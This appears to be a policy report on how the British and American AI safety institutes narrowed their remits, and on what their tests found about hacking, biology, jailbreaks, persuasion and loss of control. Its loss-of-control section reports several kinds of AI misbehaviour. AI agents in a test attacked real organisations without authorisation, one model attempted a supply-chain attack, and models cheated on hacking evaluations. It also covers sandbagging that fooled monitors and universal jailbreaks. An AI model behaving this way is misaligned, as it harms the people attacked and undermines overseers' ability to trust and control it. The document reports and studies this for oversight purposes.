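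Three "solutions" teams worked on safeguards, control (keeping a model within set limits) and alignment (building a model that does not attempt harm).

The institute kept all four testing areas from the 2023 founding paper in some form. It split dual-use capabilities into three areas, covering hacking, science and crime. It moved persuasion, which the founders had counted as a dual-use capability, to a human influence area. Human influence and societal resilience took over much of what the founders had called societal impacts, and the safeguards team continued the work on how easily people can break a model's protections.

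Three teams now worked on loss of control: autonomous systems, control and alignment. Kyle's February press release was therefore a poor indication of what the staff would work on.

Societal resilience was a new activity for 2025. Its team was to track how people and organisations use AI, and to model large-scale risks such as overreliance on AI, labour market upheaval and instability caused by many AI agents interacting. This list is much broader than any in the press release, but it omits bias, which Kyle had excluded.

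The institute explained its choice of areas in two slightly different ways. In one passage, it gave priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security. In another, it said its areas could do both. Emotional attachment to a chatbot might harm many people but hardly threatens national security, so only the first criterion explains why the institute kept studying it.

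### Two years of test results

On 18 December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the first public overview of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. The report did not name the models. Many of its charts show the best score any model had achieved by each date, so the lines can rise or level off but cannot fall.

The institute had not published a second edition by late October 2026, but newer figures exist for hacking. The latest doubling time in the table comes from the directors' letter of November 2026, as reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The latest comparison of open-weight and closed models comes from a July 2026 post by the institute.

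| What the institute measured | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the length of hacking tasks to double | about 8 months (2025) | under 5 months (February 2026) |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks completed | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Lag of open-weight models in hacking | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |
| Best biology score, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |
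| Software tasks of an hour or more completed | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Self-replication tasks completed | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |

To measure hacking ability, staff ask experts how long each task would take a human specialist, then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. The strongest models released since February 2026 have improved faster still, according to Woollacott.

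Some of this acceleration may come from the tests themselves. The expert times are estimates, and the AI Security Institute describes its set of hacking tasks as narrow. It also found in 2026 that the most advanced models appear to improve at a different rate when testers raise the limit on an agent's computing power. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, a problem the American centre had also found.

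Models have also progressed rapidly on longer exercises. In 2025 the institute put models in a simulated computer network where an attacker has to find nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark the stages of an attack. It published results for the first three, and models increasingly found the easiest but seldom the other two. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

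### Biology and the safeguards around it

By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had evidence of uplift in biology as well as the question scores that Kyle had cited in Munich. It asked people without scientific expertise to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

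The ratio of 4.7 compares odds, not probabilities. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, it would mean that just over half of the other group did. The institute did not give the actual rates in its report.

The institute uses a language model to score protocols written by models on a scale from one to ten. A score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential. To check the scores, staff had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

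Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, so the most important question is whether a novice can do the laboratory work. The institute said that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures, and the link between use and success may reflect diligence, since more diligent participants could have both asked more questions and worked more carefully.

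Models also became good at explaining why an experiment had gone wrong. The best scored nearly 90 per cent higher than human experts, who scored 44 per cent. In mid-2025 models first beat experts at doing this from photographs, which matters because a novice may not know how to describe the problem. Models remained weak at designing plasmids, rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences online but often joined them in the wrong order.

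As models became more useful to scientists, some developers made them harder to misuse. The institute's staff still found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested, though some systems took much more effort than others. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert got answers about biological misuse from the earlier one in ten minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the later one.

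This progress was mostly limited to biology and to certain developers. The same model could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, and open-weight models remained hard to protect. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so better protection evidently depends on how much a developer puts into it.

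In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without an expert devising each one. The hours an expert needs to break a system may therefore become a less useful measure of its security. In October the institute reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the effect.

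### Little published on crime

Despite the new criminal misuse team, the institute's index has three posts about crime. Two of them are the July 2025 recruitment article and the December 2025 account of the work on child sexual abuse material. According to UKTN, the institute had not yet decided in July what its interventions would be.

The third describes a way to measure how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The institute published it in February 2026 and filed it under societal resilience, so the criminal misuse team may not have produced it. The research agenda included no results from the team's test of whether models comply with criminal requests.

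The February announcement gave fraud and child abuse as much prominence as weapons and hacking, but the institute's published work covers them far less than it covers hacking. The institute may have shared more with the police and the Home Office, since it planned to help them decide where to put their resources.

### Persuasion and emotional reliance

One of the institute's best-known studies since the renaming, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, is about political persuasion. According to the institute, researchers recorded people's attitudes on political issues before and after a conversation with a language model, and compared the changes with those in a control group. They gave a range of open models the same final stage of training, so that any difference between them would come from their size.

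Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference than making it larger. In one method, the system generated several replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most convincing. With such training, small open models could rival much larger ones. A campaign or a foreign government would therefore not need the most advanced models to persuade people.

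The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts that the listener could check. This instruction also made the models less accurate, as did training them to persuade. People seem to have responded to the appearance of evidence, even when some of it was wrong.

In a separate, more reassuring study, the institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about their use of AI in the week before the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32 per cent had used AI to research election topics, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. In experiments, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet themselves, and their belief in misinformation fell by about the same amount.

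The two studies are compatible because one included models that researchers had trained or instructed to persuade, while the other examined people looking for information. The institute acknowledged that other research had found that chatbots increased belief in misinformation.

The institute also studied emotional reliance on AI, though this has a much weaker connection to security than political persuasion, which a hostile state could use. It surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British census and found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight per cent did so every week and 4 per cent every day.

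Researchers also studied an online forum where more than two million people discuss Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, users posted at more than 30 times the usual hourly rate. Many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who complain on a forum during an outage are probably among the heaviest users, so the posts are evidence that some users become dependent, but they don't show how many.

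In 2026 the institute continued this line of work with studies that would have fit in at the old AI Safety Institute. It tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. It also found that how people phrase a question affects how much a model flatters or agrees with them, and it ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

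### Loss of control and alignment

The institute tests for several abilities that a model would need in order to escape human control. It built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to test one of these, self-replication. The evaluations cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers and keeping it running there. The institute tracked 11 of the 20 over time. By summer 2025 the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

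The institute also looked for sandbagging, deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. Staff then searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that did it unprompted and found none, though a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on what models wrote in their reasoning, so it could have missed sandbagging that didn't show up there.

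In 2026, more worrying evidence came from the institute's own hacking tests. Between late July and late September, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

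This incident differs from the government's February 2025 examples of security risks, which all involved deliberate misuse. The testers wanted a contained exercise, and the agents caused harm by going beyond it. Because this happened during a test of hacking skills, it is weak evidence of how often agents would do the same in ordinary office work. But it gave the institute a real case of a problem it had previously studied mostly in simulations.

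The control team tries to catch such behaviour. The AI Security Institute built ControlArena, a collection of test environments that imitate the computer systems of leading AI developers. Researchers give an agent a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one, such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging safety research. They then measure whether restrictions and monitors stop the agent from carrying out the harmful task. By July 2026, staff were also testing the monitors that AI companies use internally.

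Alignment is further from the usual meaning of security. The institute wrote in its agenda that no known method reliably prevents sufficiently capable AI systems from getting around safeguards and causing harm. Its alignment team first aimed to ensure that AI systems stay honest even if they become far more capable than people.

The team wanted to prove mathematically that a model will be honest if its training converges (reaches a stable end point). Experiments and further theory would then have to show that real training does converge.

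One proposed form of training is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge questions too complex to check directly. But a dishonest debater may be able to produce a convoluted argument much faster than an honest one can refute it. Producing such an argument takes polynomial time, which grows with the size of the problem n at a rate such as n², while refuting it takes exponential time, such as 2ⁿ. If n is 50, that is 2,500 steps against more than a thousand trillion. The team hoped to find rules of debate that remove this advantage.

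The institute also funds other researchers' work on alignment through a programme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. Alignment mostly concerns future systems, so this substantial commitment would have been much harder to justify under the American remit, which focuses on "demonstrable" risks.

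### Publications by subject

The blog index begins in February 2024, so it also covers the year before the renaming. The table sorts its 97 posts by main subject.

| Main subject | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 17 |
| Hacking | 1 | 9 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
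| Crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 |
| Testing methods and tools | 6 | 12 |
| Partnerships, general tests and news | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The share of posts about loss of control rose from 8 per cent to 24 per cent, and the share about hacking from 4 per cent to about 13. The share about people and society rose slightly, from 8 per cent to 11, though no post after the renaming is about bias.

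Some posts could go in more than one row. Three of the 17 posts on loss of control deal with unauthorised supply-chain attacks, and counting them as hacking instead would make the totals 14 for loss of control and 12 for hacking. The table also understates the early work on hacking and biology, because three posts from 2024 reported tests of several dangers at once.

Secrecy probably explains much of the low count for chemistry and biology, since the institute left the details of its dual-use science programme out of the research agenda. It has less reason to keep research on control and alignment secret, which probably makes that work look larger by comparison.

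### The directors' letter of November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham had been in office since July. The letter is dated 29 November, and the institute published it the next day at his request.

Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

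Their main concern was that AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities. Better models can do more research, which may produce even better models. If this cycle ran without human involvement, it would be recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this prospect had come much closer in recent months.

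The same process could make the security risks worse. Faster research would produce models that can help with cyber attacks or biological weapons sooner, and might leave testers too little time to measure the risks or develop safeguards. The institute also noted reasons why progress might slow.

The evidence is stronger for the first half of the directors' warning than for the second. The institute has measured the growth of hacking ability for several years and found it accelerating. It has no comparable measure of how well people can oversee AI systems, so nobody can directly compare the two trends. The other evidence on oversight is mixed, so the directors' uncertainty was justified. The jailbreaks, the cheating and the incident with Mythos 5 all suggest that oversight is weak, but the best safeguards against biological misuse became about 40 times harder to break between two models released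 six months apart.

Hacking was still an urgent concern. Days earlier, a cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. Woollacott reported that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But Burnham's central demand was that people always keep control of AI systems.

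The Prime Minister asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office calls the agreement he wants from Britain's 2027 G20 presidency a compact on "AI safety". Kyle had removed that term from the institute's name 21 months earlier.

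## Which risks were dropped, which moved and which stayed

The British and American institutes both kept hacking and chemical and biological weapons in their remits, and both stopped publishing work on bias. For most other risks, the remits are a poor guide to what staff did next, especially in Britain, where researchers kept studying several harms that ministers had left out of the new priorities.

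In the table, the British founding remit comes from the November 2023 policy paper, and the 2025 remit comes from Kyle's February announcement and his letter to Parliament. The American founding remit comes from Biden's executive order, the centre's 2024 strategy and the October 2024 memorandum, and the 2025 remit comes from Lutnick's June statement. "Later work" means work published by late November 2026. "No" means only that the government did not name the subject.

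| Risk | UK founding remit | UK 2025 remit | UK later work | US founding remit | US 2025 remit | US later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out | None | Yes | No | None |
| Misinformation and synthetic content | Yes | No | Some | Yes | Foreign influence only | Chinese models only |
| Psychological harm | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Data leaks only | Yes | No | Data theft only |
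| Persuasion | Yes | No | Yes | No | Foreign influence only | None |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A little |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Other crime | No | Yes | A little | Fraud | No | None |

### Where the work departed from the remit

Research on persuasion and psychological harm continued in Britain because staff gave it a new justification. In its May 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute argued that AI systems able to manipulate large groups of people could cause social instability. It also planned to use its knowledge of human influence in its work on cyber attacks, since many attackers begin by tricking an employee. The team studied open attempts to persuade, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. Most of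 this would have counted as research on societal impacts in 2023.

In one of the team's experiments, a "detective" chats with another player and tries to guess that player's gender. The other player has instructions either to be honest or to deceive, and people and chatbots can play both parts. The researchers wanted to measure how well a chatbot could read people's intentions and manipulate them into giving away personal information, abilities they called a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control. They also wanted to know whether some groups are easier to deceive than others, which is close to the questions about unequal effects that Kyle had ruled out.

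Another planned study also came close to bias research. The team planned to test whether people who ask a model for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The institute's 2024 experiment also covered career advice, but it compared the advice given to richer and poorer teenagers. A researcher could collect the same conversations for both studies, and the ban on bias work would apply only to comparing the richer and poorer groups.

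Both bodies kept working on privacy, but in a narrower form. The founders had listed "privacy harms" among the effects of AI's ordinary use in society, which could include a company learning more about its customers than they would like. In July 2025, the British institute took part in an international exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, along with fraud and cybersecurity threats. The American centre's work on hijacked agents also covered password theft. Both bodies now treated privacy as protecting data from theft, so neither examined what a model's legitimate operator might do with it.

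Misinformation is harder to classify because the British government dropped it from its announcement of the institute's new name, but the institute kept working on it. Jennings-Trace wrote at the time, in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, that "safety" had covered misinformation spread by chatbots as well as security threats. Seven months after the name change, the institute published its study of whether chatbots misinform voters. It had also put the mass distribution of AI-generated content on a list of large-scale risks to model.

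In America, the gap between the June remit and the centre's publications is widest for biology and chemistry, which were priorities in the remit but are hardly mentioned in the publications. Slides that NIST presented in March 2026 suggest the centre did more than it published. They describe assessments of models' abilities in the "cyber, chemical, and biological domains", coordinated across government. The National Institutes of Health still belonged to the TRAINS taskforce, although Lutnick had not named it as a partner. The taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies, so secrecy probably explains the small number of publications better than neglect does.

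### Who took over the dropped subjects

Kyle had said that a grant competition and work on AI assurance would cover bias, but the competition was over by July 2025. Assurance mostly concerns the organisations that use AI systems, and it usually begins after a developer has released the underlying model.

Two British regulators have duties that overlap with the other dropped subjects. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which covers privacy and some unfair automated decisions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers illegal content and content harmful to children but not most lawful misinformation. Both can investigate and fine companies, but neither law requires a developer to submit a new model for testing before release. Parliament passed both laws before the institute opened, so the regulators gained no new duties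 when Kyle narrowed its work.

The European Commission has stronger legal authority to examine these subjects. The EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The Commission could therefore test a leading model for discrimination if it thought the problem serious enough. However, a company can release a model without waiting for such an evaluation, and the Commission's job is to protect people in the EU.

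American states can regulate some of the same harms. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law applies to finished services and does not create a state laboratory for frontier models. It also did not replace any of the American centre's work, because psychological harm was never one of the centre's named subjects.

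The most direct American successor is NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is in the same agency as the centre. It runs evaluations of generative AI that cover text, images, video, computer code and deepfakes. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme gives organisations resources for evaluating their own systems and considering the good and bad effects of using them. ARIA is the closest match in the March slides to the British institute's old work on societal impacts.

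NIST's slides describe privileged access to models for the centre but not for the laboratory. Under the centre's agreements, companies give it this access before and after release and waive their terms of service so that staff can try to jailbreak the models. NIST thus has one group that measures deepfakes and social effects, and another that can examine unreleased models but has no instruction to look for these harms. It could combine the two, but the slides include no plan to do so.

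Later announcements have not clearly filled the gap. In July 2026, NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in certain areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data would make it harder for developers to train models on the test questions, but a performance test does not necessarily measure harm.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it by September. Outsiders could not check whether the framework covered anything besides security.

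Several bodies can therefore act on the dropped harms, but only the European Commission has a clear power to examine a frontier model for them. This matters less for bias than it would for weapons, because a university can test a released chatbot for bias and the developer can then correct it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model that helps people make a pathogen. But by the time a university publishes its results, a biased model may already be part of thousands of products. A government test before release would let the developer fix the fault before it reached them.

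### What happened to the synthetic content guidance

In March 2024 the American centre's director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a focus on monitoring synthetic content, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024). By June, slides from NIST (2024) divided the centre's plan into testing, guidance and research. Testing would begin with capabilities that could threaten national security, while detecting synthetic content came under guidance. The centre had planned to advise others on the subject, so dropping it in 2025 did not end an established programme of model tests.

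The US AI Safety Institute released its first guidance on synthetic content on 20 November 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. That week, the new international network of institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

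The guidance, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024), surveys technical methods. Some methods mark content when a system creates it. A watermark is a signal inside an image, recording or text that software can later recognise, while metadata attached to a file can record where it came from and how it was edited. Other methods try to detect fakes that carry no such mark. The two approaches complement each other because a company can mark its own model's output but cannot make a forger using another model do the same.

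Trump revoked the executive order behind this work two months later, but the guidance was still on NIST's website on 30 March 2026. The centre's June 2025 remit included no instruction to develop the guidance further, so by then the Information Technology Laboratory was doing most of NIST's active work on fakes.

The White House's AI Action Plan asked NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. According to the March slides, NIST planned to set up a pilot group of forensic specialists early in 2026 and consult experts at the Secret Service. It planned to release an initial kit in September, with tools, data and a system for comparing detectors. The aim was for examiners to assess deepfakes consistently, using tools reliable enough for court.

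A court benchmark could be very useful to judges, who need to know how often a detector is wrong, but it serves examiners who already suspect a particular recording. The 2024 guidance also covered ways to label content at its source, which could help people who have no reason to be suspicious. The subject moved within NIST, and its main beneficiaries changed from the public to the courts.

### What happened to the risk framework

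NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before the American centre existed. The framework lists privacy and the management of harmful bias among the features of trustworthy AI. In July 2024 NIST added a companion profile on the risks of generative AI.

NIST has been slow to carry out the White House's July 2025 instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. In March 2026, NIST listed a revised framework under "Looking Ahead". On 7 April it released a concept note for another companion profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. In June, the agency's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still had the original version for download, with a notice that it was being revised.

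The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) carried a similar notice in August 2026, over a year after the instruction, and quoted the three subjects that the White House wanted removed. NIST still supplied the text, which might contain the material it had said it would delete. That autumn the agency renamed its general AI page *Super intelligence* but kept the framework among the page's main links.

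The delay reduced the effect of the White House's instruction, since companies could still use the 2023 text to manage bias and privacy risks. The new profile also suggests that NIST was putting its effort into infrastructure. Operators of power grids or water systems need advice on AI, but the profile will do little for someone whom a recruitment system treats unfairly. Even the unrevised framework cannot replace a testing body, because organisations choose whether to follow it and mostly check their own work.

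### The critics' case

The criticism that the changes pull civilian testing towards defence should be considered separately from the criticism that they leave no official body testing for everyday harms.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in a statement on the British renaming that frontier models were themselves a danger to national security when armed forces used them. Attackers could exploit weaknesses in the models or extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate this. But she warned that superficial checks could give such systems official approval before they were ready, and wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships.

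Khlaaf's prediction about defence fits the American centre better than the British institute. By March 2026, the TRAINS taskforce included the National Security Agency as well as the defence department. One of its goals was to give its findings to security agencies "for use in their mission space". The agencies could use those findings to protect the public from attacks, but also to decide how to use AI themselves. The British institute works with defence scientists too, but its published work on persuasion, chatbots and human oversight has little to do with equipping soldiers.

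The British institute has published ways around the safeguards of leading models and reported unauthorised attacks by AI agents during its own testing, so its record does not support the fear that it would be too lenient with AI models. Khlaaf's concern about industry is harder to dismiss. The institute's blog lists a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs in February 2026 and another with Microsoft that May. Cooperation gives testers access they might not otherwise get, but it also gives them a reason to avoid offending the companies that provide it.

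Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who would deal with everyday harms once the British institute excluded bias. Carvao objected that the American change put speed and competitiveness ahead of public accountability. Both objections apply when a government stops measuring a harm, because the public then has less evidence to hold developers or the government to account.

### How well do the replies hold up?

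Kyle replied to Birtwistle's question that other parts of government were dealing with these subjects. Kelly had made a similar point about the American centre in 2024, when she left lenders and employers that use AI to their existing regulators. This is a good answer for harm in a particular case, because an equality regulator or a court is better placed than a testing institute to decide whether a bank treated a customer unlawfully.

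That answer is much weaker for frontier models. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government promised not to duplicate the work of existing organisations, but it still included bias in the institute's evaluations and suggested developing tools to find bias in training data. It also wanted the institute to focus on research that universities and industry could not or would not do. By that standard, Kyle needed to show that someone else had begun testing frontier models for bias, and an expiring grant competition was not evidence of that.

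A second defence is that a small team has to choose which risks to work on. A government spokesperson told SC UK's *More Than a Name* that the British institute's mandate was now "crystal clear" and that it would concentrate on the most serious risks. Few people can build a realistic test of a cyber attack or judge instructions for handling a virus, so there is an obvious benefit in keeping those specialists on that work.

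However, the British institute had room for new subjects. In 2025 it called itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it started work on criminal misuse and societal resilience. An experiment like the one on career advice takes far less effort than a virus study. Limited staff could explain why bias was a low priority, but not why Kyle ruled it out altogether.

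The defence is somewhat better for the American centre, which had to cover fast-moving developments in hacking and weapons. But Lutnick also gave it duties on foreign competition, the adoption of foreign models and opposition to foreign regulation at the same time, and those take staff time too. He was giving the centre different work as well as protecting its work on the most dangerous capabilities.

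The spokesperson also claimed that the new mandate matched what the public expected of the institute, but the institute's own research shows that public concern about AI extends beyond weapons and crime. In a survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should disclose that it is not human and should refrain from expressing emotions. They were not asked about the institute's priorities, so the survey cannot show that they opposed the change.

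Even some supporters of the new name had a broader idea of security than the government. Suzanne Button, a technology executive at the software company Elastic, told SC UK that the change was "a logical and necessary step". She listed misinformation, the manipulation of public debate and automated cyber attacks among the threats that justified it. Neither misinformation nor manipulation was among the priorities in the government's press release.

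Critics who expected the British institute to end all its work on society were wrong. It kept much of this work, and its studies of persuasion, emotional reliance and information for voters show that a security remit need not confine researchers to weapons and hacking. But the British government explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech, and the American centre has published nothing comparable on persuasion or emotional reliance.

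## How a narrower remit changes the ranking of risks

Kyle put bias outside the institute's remit, so the institute does not consider it when ranking risks. If he had only given bias a low priority, the institute could still have assigned staff to it, and could have moved it up the list if new evidence made it look more serious.

### A worked example

Suppose a testing body with 40 evaluators scores each of five risks out of 100, then assigns staff in proportion to the scores. The numbers here are invented and do not describe either institute.

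Forty people are divided among the risks within the remit in proportion to each risk's score, so a risk outside the remit gets no one, however high its score.

| Risk | Score | Staff if all five are admitted | Staff if only the first two are admitted | Staff if only the first three are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 80 | 9.8 | 20.6 | 14.2 |
| Biological weapons | 75 | 9.2 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
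| Loss of control | 70 | 8.6 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Psychological harm | 60 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 40 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |

Loss of control scores only five points lower than biological weapons. Under a remit that covers all five risks, it therefore gets about half a staff member fewer. Under the two-risk remit, it gets no staff, while biological weapons get a team of 19.

If new evidence raised the score for loss of control to 95, the highest on the list, the split under the three-risk remit would become 12.8 people for hacking, 12.0 for biological weapons and 15.2 for loss of control. Under the two-risk remit, it would stay at 20.6 for hacking and 19.4 for biological weapons.

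Excluding a risk also reduces work on it much more than giving it a low score does. If the body halved its score for bias to 20 but kept all five risks in its remit, 2.6 people would still work on bias. That might be enough to run something like the British institute's career advice experiment again.

The two-risk remit resembles the American one of June 2025, and the three-risk remit resembles the British one of February 2025. The real remits were looser, because the American list of examples began with "such as" and British staff kept studying psychological harm though Kyle had not told them to. Bias fits the example best, since the British institute's blog has no posts about it after the renaming.

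*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, objects that the British institute's scope changed through a political rather than a technical decision. A scope rule makes the institute's own evidence less useful for correcting its priorities. A biologist can use test results to argue that a risk score of 75 is too high, but test results cannot show that a minister was wrong to exclude a subject. Ministers are still entitled to choose public priorities, and scoring risks also involves value judgements.

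### Which harms are easy to demonstrate

The Commerce Department wanted the American centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks. That focus favours harms that can be tested with a clear pass or fail. In a typical hacking test, for example, a model either finds the hidden piece of text or does not. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to test because it may take months to develop and affect people differently. Researchers would also have to separate the chatbot's effect on lonely people from the tendency of lonely people to use chatbots, and the developer might replace the model before they had an answer.

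In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that very high standards of evidence lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group of people, but the model may still describe groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to detect. They also warn about unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

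Some AI companies also use the quality of the evidence to decide which risks to consider. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers typically monitor between two and four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they leave out others. The AI company Cohere explained that it excluded autonomy and self-replication partly because the research on them was methodologically immature. Immature research is a good reason to be cautious about conclusions, but also a reason to do better research, and a company is unlikely to do that research on a risk it has excluded.

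The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described similar gaps in the evidence on loss of control. The probability of this risk was especially contested. Researchers still needed to work out which abilities a model would require and to observe more cases of misaligned behaviour, in which a system pursues aims its operators did not intend. They had done particularly little work on "passive" scenarios, where people lose control without AI systems actively undermining it. The report warned that if the risk is substantial, dealing with it will require a great deal of work in advance.

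However, a preference for measurable risks does not always favour security over everyday harms. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A social bias benchmark supplied 58,492 of the questions. None of the 194,955 tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

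The result depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. The British institute's RepliBench shows that self-replication can be tested. But bias was evidently one of the easier subjects to measure, so a preference for measurable risks cannot explain why the American remit left it out.

### Why untested risks go on looking small

The tests an institute runs now produce the evidence it later uses to set priorities. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute could show how quickly models were improving at hacking, and an official who wanted more staff for this work could cite the trend. The institute had no such figures for bias, and ministers may easily mistake this for evidence that bias does no harm.

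The worked example shows how quickly this could distort a ranking. Suppose that, after a year, test results raise the score of each tested risk by 10%, and officials lower the score of each untested risk by 10% because they have heard nothing alarming. Under the two-risk remit, the score for biological weapons rises from 75 to 82.5 and the score for loss of control falls from 70 to 63. The gap grows from 5 points to 19.5, although nobody has learned anything about loss of control.

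Tests can also make a risk look smaller. The British institute's study of voters, for example, was fairly reassuring about chatbots and misinformation. Without tests, officials cannot find out whether they have overestimated or underestimated a risk.

Some people already treat a shortage of evidence as a reason not to act. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there had not been "massive evidence" of it. A government that accepts this argument and then stops looking for discrimination makes the argument harder to disprove.

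Good results on the risks that testers cover can also give false comfort. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analysed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already understood. It warned that concentrating on well-known dangers could create unwarranted confidence, and recommended that benchmark designers state which risks they leave out. US AISI and UK AISI had included a similar caveat in their 2024 report on o1, calling their results a partial assessment and saying that judging the size and probability of a risk also required other information.

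Researchers outside government can supply some of the missing evidence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers reported little on bias, and less over time, while outsiders covered it more broadly and rigorously. Evidence about bias will therefore keep appearing whatever the British institute does.

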